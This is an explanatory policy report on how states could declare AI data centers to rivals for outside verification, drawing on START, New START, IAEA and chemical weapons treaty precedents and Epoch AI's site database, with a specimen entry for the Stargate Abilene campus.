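# AI data centers as declared sites that other states can check from outside

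## What an AI data center is and why states might declare one

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. The largest use as much electricity as a city. A state could make a site declaration, which is a formal statement to other states that a facility exists at a given place with given features, such as its size. Arms control treaties similarly had the United States and the Soviet Union list their missile bases. The states that receive a declaration could check it from outside against satellite images, heat, electricity records and building permits. Site declarations for AI data centers are still a proposal.

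### What is inside

Many AI data centers do their computing on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Most of these GPUs come from the American company Nvidia. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, the TPU and Trainium respectively. Technicians mount the chips in servers and stack the servers in racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs on about half a square meter of floor, and its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research institute Epoch AI. A rack in an ordinary data center uses about 10 kilowatts. A site with 1,000 megawatts (MW) for its computers could power nearly ten thousand of the Nvidia racks.

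Operators pack the chips this tightly because training splits one enormous calculation across thousands of chips. The chips have to exchange partial results constantly, which is faster over short links. Cables and switches join the racks into a network, and optical fiber can join one building to the next. These connections are not visible from above, so a satellite image of two neighboring halls cannot show whether they work as one machine or two.

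Electricity comes from the public grid, on-site power plants, or both. Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, was planned to run on its own gas turbines at first and connect to the grid as it grew. Transformers lower the voltage to a level the servers can use. Diesel generators provide backup power during interruptions, and the plans for one of Anthropic's data centers include 238 of them.

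Almost all the electricity that goes into the computers becomes heat, released as current flows through the wiring and as transistors switch. An aluminum smelter stores part of its electricity in the metal, and a pumping station stores some in the water it raises, but computers store almost none, and the light that carries their results out through optical fiber has very little energy. A site whose computers draw 1,000 MW must therefore remove nearly 1,000 MW of heat for as long as they run.

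Air carries heat too poorly to cool racks this dense, so pumps push a liquid coolant through metal plates on top of the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the computer hall to a chiller, a machine that works like a very large refrigerator. In one common design, a second loop of water carries the heat from the chiller to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. In another, fans draw outside air across the chiller's coils. Both designs release the heat outdoors, and rows of chillers beside a building are easy to see in satellite images. Analysts can even estimate the size of the site from the chillers.

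### How large the sites are

A data center's size can be measured by its IT power, which is the electricity used by the computing equipment alone, or by its facility power, which adds cooling, power conversion and lighting. Epoch AI compiles a public database of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how such sites are built. In late 2026 it covers 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts) and a facility power of 19.6 GW. For comparison, New York City's demand peaks at 11 GW. The database's figures are capacities. Average draw is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because machines are idle or under maintenance some of the time.

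A data center's computing capacity depends on its chips as well as its power in megawatts, because some chips do more calculation than others with the same electricity. The usual unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip working with 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI. Four American sites rank near the top by both power and computing capacity. The last column below is one of Epoch AI's figures divided by the other.

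| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | about 790 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | about 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | about 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | about 1,210 |

A declaration that gave only megawatts would rank New Carlisle first of the four sites, although it is third by computing capacity. Amazon uses Trainium chips in its data centers, and on these figures New Carlisle provides about two thirds as much computing per megawatt as the other three.

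The fifth-largest site by power, DayOne Nusajaya, is in Malaysia. China's known sites are much smaller. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

All of these numbers will age quickly. The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is about 2.3-fold growth a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, held the capacity record that August with 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and Colossus 2 has about fourteen times that. An annual list could therefore miss more than a doubling of both records between editions. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

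### Why a rival would want to know

The most obvious reason to declare an AI data center is fear of surprise. A government that cannot see how much computing capacity its rival has must guess, and cautious planners guess high. They then build to match their guess, and the rival's planners do the same. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* describes this danger as an AI arms race and argues that trusted ways to check claims about advanced AI could reduce it. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) includes avoiding worst-case thinking among the lessons of nuclear verification for AI.

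Public forecasts of a site's capacity are only somewhat helpful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would have a capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. With a month of the year left, its estimated capacity is 1.1 million. That forecast is respectable for a site in an open society with public permits. A defense ministry would forecast less accurately for a site in a closed society, so a declaration of planned capacity would be more useful to it.

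A list of data centers can alarm other states as well as reassure them, since a state that learns it is far behind may speed up. An exchange of lists between the United States and China would also be uneven. Epoch AI's public database already contains a good part of what an American list would, so China would probably reveal more new information.

A second reason to declare data centers is that states would need to know where a forbidden training run could take place if they ever agreed to limit the training of powerful AI systems. The UN board argues for watching computing hardware because advanced AI cannot do without it and because it is physical, countable and in few hands, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Electricity needs narrow the search further. According to Epoch AI's explainer, 30 GW of AI data centers would use about 2.5% of China's power generation and 5% of America's,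 but some 90% of Britain's. Most countries could host at most a few giant sites. A list of sites cannot show how anyone uses the chips, though. Even when analysts have watched a building since construction began, outsiders often do not know for sure whose work is running inside.

States might also declare a data center to improve crisis stability, meaning that neither side feels much pressure to strike first when relations break down. If a vast unexplained complex goes up in a rival's desert during a tense month, officials may take it for a secret military project. They would have one less reason to panic if the complex had been on a list of declared sites for a year, with its size and expected opening date. But a saboteur could use the same entry to find the site. The UN board calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and considers it most acute where basic facts such as location or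 computing capacity could reveal other strategic secrets.

These two purposes call for rather different declarations. If a state declares its sites only to build confidence, with no limit on what it may own, it can choose what to include, and a 20% error in one entry does little harm as long as the overall picture is accurate. If it is tempted to misreport at all, it may be to exaggerate. Under a binding limit, each declared megawatt counts against an allowance, so the state is tempted to leave things out, and small errors start to matter.

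Suppose a treaty capped every site at 1,000 MW of IT power, and a rival's analysts estimated from one site's cooling equipment that its facility power was 1,300 MW. Epoch AI puts facility power at 20 to 50% above IT power. The site's IT power could therefore be between about 870 and 1,080 MW, and the analysts could not tell whether the owner had broken the treaty. The same estimate would be good enough for a confidence-building list, but a binding limit would need better measurements, a margin written into the rule, or a procedure for settling doubts.

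### Checking from outside

A state would do much of the checking by national technical means, meaning its own satellites and other remote sensors, which can examine another state without entering its territory. The phrase comes from the nuclear treaties of the 1970s. Commercial satellite images and public permits are not national technical means, since anyone can obtain them, but they show what an outsider can learn without secret equipment. An intelligence agency can presumably see more, but it may be unwilling to show its evidence, which is a problem when it wants to persuade third countries that a declaration is false.

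Whatever the equipment, a state checking a declaration has to find out whether the entries are true (correctness) and whether anything that should be on the list is missing (completeness). Inspectors of civilian nuclear programs use the same two terms, and the difference between them matters more than any detail of sensors or units.

A state's list of declared data centers can be correct but incomplete. A rival could confirm all twenty sites on a list, to the megawatt, and still miss an undeclared site larger than any of them, because further checks of the declared sites would not reveal it. Analysts can check a declared site at its known coordinates and look again a week later. To check that the list is complete, they have to search the whole country, and if they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong places. Even a long search that finds nothing therefore cannot quite prove the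 list complete, although finding a single undeclared site would prove it incomplete.

Arms control negotiators have faced this problem before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how, in early 1963, Washington and Moscow were divided over how many on-site inspections to accept each year under a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to inspect sites in person.

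In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database of data centers, compiled from open sources and then covering 86 sites, accounted for 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Much of the other 56% may be in smaller sites or in places the staff had not yet reached, so it would be wrong to treat that share as hidden. But without investigating, an outsider cannot tell a concealed site from one that nobody has cataloged yet.

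Whether a list of declared sites is complete also depends on what counts as one data center. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run specialized AI hardware. That works well for a database, but in a treaty with a threshold of 300 MW, for example, a shorter distance limit could turn one 1,000 MW campus into five 200 MW sites, none of which would have to be declared. Panda, who comes to AI from nuclear policy, calls definitions both annoying and critical.

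### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

No known agreement requires any state to declare its AI data centers to another. The United States and China have begun discussing AI risk, but the reported agenda covers incidents, testing and military use. After a September 2026 summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

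In a November 10 speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. One aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A voluntary exchange of site lists would suit that aim, but Bessent did not propose one.

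The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. President Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, while President Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against its security risks. China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account of the meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent reported one concrete agreement between the leaders, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Their next meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

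Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) names four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve good ends, such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The demand for openness is the closest to a declaration of data centers, but it applies to companies and covers the dangers of their systems, and it doesn't mention where the data centers are. Before the Miami summit, Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards for discussion, which should give more detail. Chatham House's *How the UK should push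 for safer AI* (2026) points to the harder problem, which is that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

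## How arms control treaties list sites

Two nuclear treaties show how rival states can list sensitive sites for each other and check the entries. The United States signed START with the Soviet Union in 1991 and New START with Russia in 2010. Both treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons, meaning land-based missiles, submarine-based missiles, and heavy bombers. Under an earlier agreement, SALT II (1979), the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged only a simple table of weapon numbers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). By 1991 they were exchanging scale maps.

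Both treaties limited the number of weapons and, except for missiles in transit or on patrol, allowed each side to keep them only at certain kinds of listed site. A missile anywhere else would suggest a violation even if its owner was well under the limit. This made it easier to check whether a list was complete, because analysts who suspected a hidden stockpile did not have to count it. A photograph of one missile in the wrong place was enough to raise a complaint. Companies can lawfully keep AI chips in almost any building, so a list of data centers would have the same advantage only if states first agreed to confine large numbers of chips to declared sites.

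### START's memorandum and its maps

START listed sites in a long memorandum of understanding that was part of the treaty and just as binding. It named each facility and gave the number and type of weapons there on September 1, 1990. Both sides had to supply updated figures 30 days after the treaty took effect in December 1994. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had taken on its obligations.

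*Annex J. Other Requirements* sets the rules for maps and coordinates. Each side gave the latitude and longitude of its sites to the nearest minute. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 km, so these coordinates were precise enough to aim a satellite camera but too coarse to separate two similar buildings on one base. If two places of the same type or appearance were within a minute of each other, the owner had to add seconds, which narrow a position to about 30 meters. If the other side still could not tell them apart, it could complain, and the owner had 15 days to clear the matter up.

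For every facility open to inspection, the owner also had to supply a scale diagram of the site showing its boundary, road and rail entrances, and a reference point. The boundary had to enclose every structure that held declared weapons or their support equipment, and to follow fences, roads, railroad tracks or rivers where possible. The diagram also had to show any other structure meant for such items and large enough to hold them, unless its doors were too small for them. The owner marked the entrances and drew the outlines of underground structures.

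Inspectors could search only inside a site's boundary, so an owner could have hidden a building by redrawing the line. To make this difficult, the negotiators required an owner who wanted to leave a building outside the line to explain what would happen to it. The owner could keep the building unchanged but stop storing weapons in it, destroy it, or alter it so that no missile would fit. The other side then had to agree to the new boundary and to a procedure for inspecting the land being removed from the site. Adding a building was much simpler, because an escort could give the inspectors an updated diagram when they arrived.

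The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* describes the twelve kinds of inspection that START allowed. Between 45 and 165 days after the treaty took effect, each side could carry out baseline inspections, visiting the other's declared facilities to compare the weapons there with the list. After that, each side could make 15 short-notice visits a year to check the updated figures, with no more than two at any one facility. When an owner closed a facility, the other side had 60 days to inspect the closure. Each side could also make three visits a year to formerly declared sites, so an owner who declared a base closed and later moved missiles back in would run some risk of discovery.

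The treaty also allowed suspect-site inspections, but only at facilities on an agreed list, three on each side, where workers might secretly assemble mobile missiles. These visits counted toward the same quota of 15. Inspectors had no automatic right to visit an unlisted place, even if a satellite image showed something odd there.

The two sides relied mainly on satellites and on counting missiles at the factory gate to find out whether any were missing from the list. American monitors lived beside the Russian missile plant at Votkinsk and checked every departing vehicle large enough to carry a mobile missile. According to the Congressional Research Service, satellites alone had left some uncertainty because they could not watch the factories all the time or always tell which trucks carried missiles.

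### New START's database

In 2002, the United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to 2,200 deployed warheads but did not define which warheads counted. Each government declared its own number, and neither could check the other's. New START, which took effect on February 5, 2011, brought back agreed definitions, counting rules, and a detailed list of sites in a shared database.

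Each side supplied its site diagrams within 45 days of signing and its data within 45 days of the treaty taking effect. It then replaced the whole set every six months. Between those updates, it had five days to report any change except in warhead numbers, which were updated only in the six-monthly set. The messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a government office in each capital that handles them around the clock. In the treaty's first 11 months, the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications.

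Receiving an entry did not count as accepting it as true. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* says this explicitly about the first exchange of data. Neither side could publish the other's coordinates, diagrams or serial numbers without agreement. The public got only totals, such as the number of deployed missiles and bombers.

START required serial numbers, called unique identifiers, only for mobile missiles. New START extended them to every long-range missile and heavy bomber. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the owner applied the number with its own technology and could not change it later. If a missile traveled in a launch canister, the canister had to have the same number. A deployed missile's number also had to appear on or near its launcher.

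Some critics pointed out that Russia issued its own serial numbers, so the United States could not be sure that each one was unique. Inspectors would catch a duplicate only if they saw both missiles, or found one at a location that did not match the database. A country hiding extra missiles under duplicate numbers would have had to keep them away from every site that inspectors might choose.

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, where inspectors checked the numbers of weapons and counted the warheads on one missile. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage depots, repair plants, test ranges and formerly declared sites. START had allowed 28 comparable visits a year, but the number of Russian facilities open to inspection fell from 60 under START to perhaps 34 by 2011. The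 quota therefore rose from 0.47 visits per facility to 0.53. A Type One inspection also covered what had taken two visits under START, so the smaller quota did not clearly make inspection weaker.

New START dropped START's suspect-site inspections and its monitors at the factory gate. Inspectors could look for undeclared missiles only at sites that were listed or had once been listed. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was partly because the United States had counted Russian missiles for 15 years and worried much less about a hidden reserve, and because Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year. States that exchanged lists of data centers would start without such a record, in an industry that is growing fast. START is therefore the better guide for a first agreement, even though New START is more recent and simpler.

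Some entries deliberately differed from what a satellite would see. A submarine in a shipyard for overhaul was still listed at its home base, because the negotiators wanted to keep inspectors out of shipyards, where neither side could protect its secrets well enough. They accepted this because satellites can generally keep track of submarines.

### From an empty silo to an inspection report

Suppose a Russian crew lifts a missile out of its silo for maintenance on March 3. Under the treaty's definitions, the missile and the silo both stop counting as "deployed" that day.

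Russia has until March 8 to notify the United States. The standard form has fields for the type of missile, the name and coordinates of the base, the silo, the serial number, the change in the number of missiles, the new total and the date. American officials use it to update the database. Russia now has one fewer missile counting toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The silo still counts toward a separate limit of 800, which includes empty launchers so that neither side can keep a large reserve ready to fill. If the missile later leaves for a repair plant, Russia must also report the move, which can take no more than 30 days.

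In May, an American team of up to ten inspectors flies to Russia. The United States has given at least 32 hours' notice without naming the site. Within four hours of landing, the team leader names this base. Within another hour, the Russians must stop anything large enough to hold a missile from leaving. They then have 24 hours to bring the team to the base. If fewer than half of the base's deployed missiles are there, the inspectors can choose another site or go home without using up one of their ten visits.

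At the base, an escort gives the team leader a marked copy of the site diagram and written figures, including the number of warheads on each deployed missile. The team leader picks one missile for a warhead count and one silo that Russia has declared empty. The Russians may cover the warheads to hide their design, but each needs its own cover so that the inspectors can count them. If the silo declared empty contains a missile, the team can count its warheads as well and record the result. In the maintenance building, the inspectors read the serial number on every stored missile. The one from March should be there or at the location given in a later notification.

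If American inspectors cannot settle a question about a building or object on the spot, they can ask the Russians to photograph it, but they may not use their own cameras. Each side keeps a copy of the photograph with the inspection report. The two governments can then take the matter to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes.

Inspectors could not count a whole arsenal in ten such visits a year, and were not meant to, but the visits made false entries risky because the owner did not know which base or missile the inspectors would choose. To go undetected, a false entry also had to agree with the notification, the serial number, the six-monthly update and the satellite images. A list of data centers without inspections would lack much of this protection. Rivals could still compare its entries with one another and with satellite images, but no inspector would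 look inside the buildings.

### Leaving satellites free to look

Both treaties relied mostly on national technical means, which are each side's own satellites and other sensors. In nearly identical articles, each side promised to use them in line with international law, not to interfere with the other side's, and not to hide things in ways that would impede checking. The rule against interference covers destroying, blinding or jamming a satellite. It dates from the 1972 agreements, which also banned concealment but did not specify what would count as impeding the other side's checks.

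The later treaties were more precise. Neither side could conceal missiles or launchers at test ranges. The ban did not apply to normal cover at missile bases or to weather shelters for weapons, because forbidding those would have disrupted ordinary operations. Either side could therefore keep a missile under a roof for years without breaking the rule.

A treaty on data centers would need a similar line between normal building practice and concealment. Every computer hall has a roof, so the chips are already out of sight. A screen over the chillers outside would be more suspicious, but local planning rules sometimes require one to reduce noise or improve the view. Negotiators would have to decide which equipment must stay visible to avoid later disputes over individual screens.

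New START also required owners to leave some things in view. After eliminating a silo, the owner had to leave it visible to satellites for 60 days. An owner could scrap a bomber by cutting off a wing or the tail, but then had to leave the pieces in the open for 60 days too. Russia and the United States also gave 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory, so that the other side's satellites had a chance to see it leave. These measures cost little and do not require letting foreigners into the site. The operator of a data center could similarly give notice before removing old chips or switching on a new hall.

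### Weapons outside national territory

A national list is easier to check if everything on it is inside the country. New START banned each side from basing its long-range nuclear weapons abroad. Basing meant a permanent home with long-term support, so bombers could still visit other countries and submarines could call at foreign ports. If a bomber was away from its base for more than 24 hours, its owner had to notify the other side, but for visits abroad the notice named only a broad region, such as East Asia or Northern Europe. The database still listed the bomber at its home base while it was away.

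Russia had leased a missile test range at Leninsk in Kazakhstan since the Soviet Union broke up, but the range was not a declared facility. The negotiators agreed that Russia would report within five days whenever a missile moved to or from the range, and that the missile would stay listed at the Russian site it had left. Russia maintained that it owned and controlled the missiles throughout. This solution worked for a few missiles at one range, with one clear owner. Rented computing capacity is harder to assign to a country, because the chips may belong to a company from one country, be located in a second and be used by a customer in a third.

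### Lists that reach civilian industry

Governments own the missile bases they declare, but companies own most large data centers. Two other agreements are more useful precedents for data centers because they cover civilian laboratories and factories.

The Additional Protocol is an agreement that a state can sign with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs. It grew largely out of an inspection failure in Iraq. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material that a state had declared. They visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research center about twice a year and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraqi scientists had been secretly working on uranium enrichment at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq's list had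 been largely correct, but it left out this work and a large enrichment plant that Iraq had built at Tarmiya.

The IAEA's board approved the model protocol in 1997. A state that adopts it must describe every building on each nuclear site, even those that contain no uranium. Each description must give the building's use, and also its contents if the use does not make them clear. The state must also supply a map and update the information by May 15 each year. Inspectors can ask to see any place on the site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. The state must also declare factories that make certain equipment, such as the rotor tubes of enrichment centrifuges, even if they are nowhere near a reactor.

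The protocol has limits that matter for AI. The IAEA is not allowed to check every entry as a matter of routine, so it has to choose where to look. The United States and China, which have the most to declare in AI, have accepted much less than Iraq would have to. Neither has agreed to describe every building on its nuclear sites to foreigners. The United States excludes activities of direct national security significance, and China's version mainly covers its nuclear cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons.

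The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further into private industry. Many chemicals with ordinary uses can also help to make weapons, so its members declare civilian plants as well as old weapons factories. Each government must pass laws that make companies report to a national office, which sends the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. More dangerous chemicals require more detailed declarations. For the most common category of plant, a government gives the name, owner, address and main activities. It states annual production only as a range (under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or more), so companies do not have to reveal their exact output to competitors.

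The convention also covers attempts to split one large site into several small ones. It defines a plant site as one or more plants in the same locality, under one operational control, with shared infrastructure. A plant site is usually listed if its plants together make more than 200 tonnes a year of certain organic chemicals. A company therefore cannot avoid listing by dividing production among neighboring workshops, though it could by building somewhere else. A site is also listed if a single plant makes more than 30 tonnes a year of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons.

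Inspectors cannot visit most of these plants in any given year. Before the pandemic, they made 241 industrial inspections a year, about one for every twenty of the roughly 5,000 sites open to them. Under the convention, a member can request a challenge inspection of a place outside the declarations, but no member did so in the first 25 years. The lists have probably done more to make dangerous production hard to hide within a known, legal industry than to uncover secret plants.

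### How New START ended

According to the US State Department, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by February 2023. While the system was working, each side had a recent location for every long-range missile and bomber the other had declared. Officials also got used to settling technical disputes together, which by most accounts continued through Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014.

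Inspections were the first part of New START to stop. The United States and Russia paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. The treaty let a government temporarily exempt a facility from inspection in exceptional circumstances, such as a natural disaster, and the negotiators had agreed that this should be infrequent. In August 2022, six months into its full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia used this clause to exempt all its facilities.

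On February 21, 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. The treaty had a procedure for withdrawal, with three months' notice, but none for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, although it promised to stay within the numerical limits and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States withheld its next data update, and from June it stopped most of its notifications too. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. It expired on February 5, 2026.

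American satellites kept working throughout, so the period gives some idea of how much outside observation can do alone. The State Department, in its report on the treaty for 2024, saw no sign of a large Russian buildup beyond the limits. But it could not confirm that Russia had stayed under the warhead limit, and thought Russia may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. Satellite images show silos, but not how many warheads are inside a missile. An analyst who lost access to a data center owner's chip figures would have a similar problem, because the buildings and chillers would still be visible but the chips would not.

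The last missile lists also remained useful after the exchange stopped, because silos don't move and missiles serve for decades. A list of data centers would become outdated much faster, because the computing capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months. Russia's suspension came about three years before the treaty expired. At that rate of doubling, a gap that long without an update would leave the largest new site with roughly 35 times the capacity of the largest one on the last list.

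## What a data center declaration would contain

An entry for an AI data center would need more fields than New START's entry for a missile base. A missile in the treaty's database kept the same serial number for life and often stayed at the same base for years, whereas a data center entry would describe a building site that several companies have a stake in and that might quadruple in size within a year. The fields would also need definitions too precise for a government to stretch.

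### A specimen entry

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a good test case because outsiders have documented it closely. The table shows roughly what the United States could have declared on March 24, 2026, when much of the campus was still a construction site. All the details except the name of the developer, Crusoe, come from Epoch AI, which estimated the power and computing figures from outside. For a real declaration, the government would collect exact numbers from the companies.

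| Field | Entry for March 24, 2026 | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Location and boundary | 5502 Spinks Rd, Abilene, Texas, with a site diagram | Yes, by satellite |
| Developer and operator of the buildings | Crusoe | Partly, from public records |
| Owner of the chips | Oracle | Partly, from company statements |
| Main user | OpenAI | Mostly on trust |
| Facility power | 288 MW | Roughly, from cooling equipment |
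| IT power | 206 MW | Roughly, with an added assumption about overhead |
| Computing capacity | 255,000 H100-equivalents | Only by guessing the chip type |
| Chips | Type and number | Mostly on trust |
| Cooling | Chillers outdoors | Yes, by satellite |
| Power sources | On-site power plant; American Electric Power | The plant, yes; how much each supplies, only partly |
| Construction stage | Buildings 1 and 2 running, 3 and 4 nearly ready, 5 and 6 unfinished | Building work, yes; operation, partly |
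| Planned expansion | 824 MW of IT power | On trust until the halls go up |

A rival could first check whether the entry's figures are consistent with each other. Facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity gives the site's peak PUE, or power usage effectiveness at full load. Here it is 1.4, so every 10 MW of computers needs another 4 MW of overhead. If the United States had halved the IT figure but not the facility figure, the peak PUE would have been 2.8, far outside the usual range of 1.2 to 1.5. A government that halved both figures would pass this test, but it would still have to explain why the site had more chillers than its declared power capacity required.

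The fields about companies depend more on trust. Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 of its 96 sites but a user for only 71, and it labels each name as confident, likely or speculative. At Abilene, it is confident about both the owner, Oracle, and the user, OpenAI. The form would also need separate fields for the chip owner and the building owner, because these are often different companies.

Chips are the hardest field to check. In a record dated May 23, Epoch AI put 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips at Abilene, which is exactly 1,400 racks of 72. It labels both the type and the number as estimates. Its analysts noticed that the newer buildings had the same design as the older ones but slightly larger chillers, which suggested the same number of servers, each using a little more power. That was consistent with the B300, whose sales were growing at the time, but a hall full of another chip with similar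 power needs would have looked the same.

### What counts as one site

Suppose a business park has four large halls. One company fills two of them with AI chips that use 120 MW of IT power per hall. A second company has 100 MW of AI chips in the third hall, and the fourth hosts ordinary websites. If a treaty sets a 300 MW threshold and counts by owner, the park contains one site of 240 MW and another of 100 MW, and neither has to be declared. If the treaty counts by location, the park is a single site of at least 340 MW and has to be declared. Epoch AI's rule of thumb could give either result, depending on whether one landlord operates the whole park.

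*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also considers how the chips are connected. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress toward AI far more capable than people. The paper's draft treaty treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the machines work together on the same tasks. An owner would therefore gain nothing by splitting a cluster between nearby buildings and connecting them with fiber. But a rival state could not check the capacity of the links from outside.

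If outsiders are to check the list, it is better to start by defining sites by location. Everything within an agreed distance would count as one site, regardless of who owned it, and the entry would name each owner separately. The network test could then add more distant halls, based on what the declaring state reports. Some harmless business parks would end up on the list, but that seems a smaller problem than leaving out a giant campus with four owners.

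The site diagram should also include the chillers, the electrical substation and any on-site power plant, since outsiders can measure these parts. If an owner drew the site boundary around only the computer halls, a rival state could not tell whether a neighboring power plant belonged to the site.

### Power installed, power used or chips present

An owner could easily evade a threshold based on power use. At the average draw Epoch AI reports, a 400 MW site would use 240 to 320 MW. Its owner could stay below a 300 MW threshold by running fewer jobs, then switch everything on when a secret training run began.

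Installed power changes only when someone brings in new equipment, much of which stands outdoors. Facility power would be easier to check than IT power because it requires no guess about overhead. However, the same power can support different amounts of computing. At New Carlisle's ratio of computing to power, 100 MW of IT power would run about 79,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 124,000 at Abilene's. As chips improve, sites below a threshold set in megawatts will be able to do more computing.

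A threshold in H100-equivalents avoids that problem, but outsiders cannot see the chips, and the unit has more than one definition. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts from the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, 989 trillion operations per second, and adjusts for the number of bits. The two methods agree on the H100, which is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. But a chip that matched the H100's 16-bit speed and had no faster 8-bit mode would count as one H100-equivalent under the draft treaty and only half of one in Epoch AI's database. A country with such chips would have a reason to argue for Epoch AI's method, which gives the lower count.

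Negotiators could combine the two measures and list any site that exceeded either a power threshold or a chip threshold. Rivals could check the power threshold from outside. The chip threshold would cover smaller sites with very efficient chips, though rivals would mostly have to take those chip counts on trust.

### When a building enters the list

The register in Scher and colleagues' draft lists chips, so it would omit a data center with no chips installed yet. A rival state might watch a huge building go up for more than a year before its owner had to declare anything. If the register is meant to prevent alarm, an entry should begin when construction does, with a planned capacity and opening date. Some projects will shrink or never open, so the entry should list planned and installed capacity separately.

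Satellite images can show cleared ground, a finished roof or a new row of chillers, but it is harder to tell from them when a completed building starts operating. In March, Epoch AI judged that buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete but were not fully operational, partly because fewer cars were parked there than beside buildings 1 and 2. According to a regulatory filing, building 4 should have been ready by then.

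Once a site was on the list, its government would send a notice when a new hall started up, when installed power changed by more than perhaps 10%, when the owner or main user changed, and when the site closed. Epoch AI's current figures for Abilene's power and computing capacity are both exactly four times those for March. This is consistent with six more halls of the same size starting up, which would have required six notices in under nine months. Epoch AI's whole database has 576 dated records for 96 sites, an average of six each. New START produced about three times as many notifications in its first 11 months as the database has records, so the paperwork for a list of large sites looks manageable.

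A notice should also make clear whether the site has changed or the government is correcting an earlier mistake. On November 6, 2026, for example, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's data center at Horinger from 184 to 170 MW and listed the change as a revision in *AI data centers updates*, the log of changes to its database. If China had sent the same numbers without an explanation, its rivals could not have told whether Huawei had removed chips. In the same revision, Epoch AI raised the site's projected power from 346 to 351 MW but lowered its projected computing capacity from 168,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so a notice that gave only projected power would have suggested growth.

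### Registers that already exist

Governments already collect some of this information for energy policy. The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation require an annual report from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. The owner or operator reports the site's name, location, floor area, installed IT power, and electricity and water use. The reports go into a European database, but the public sees only totals for each country and the EU. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

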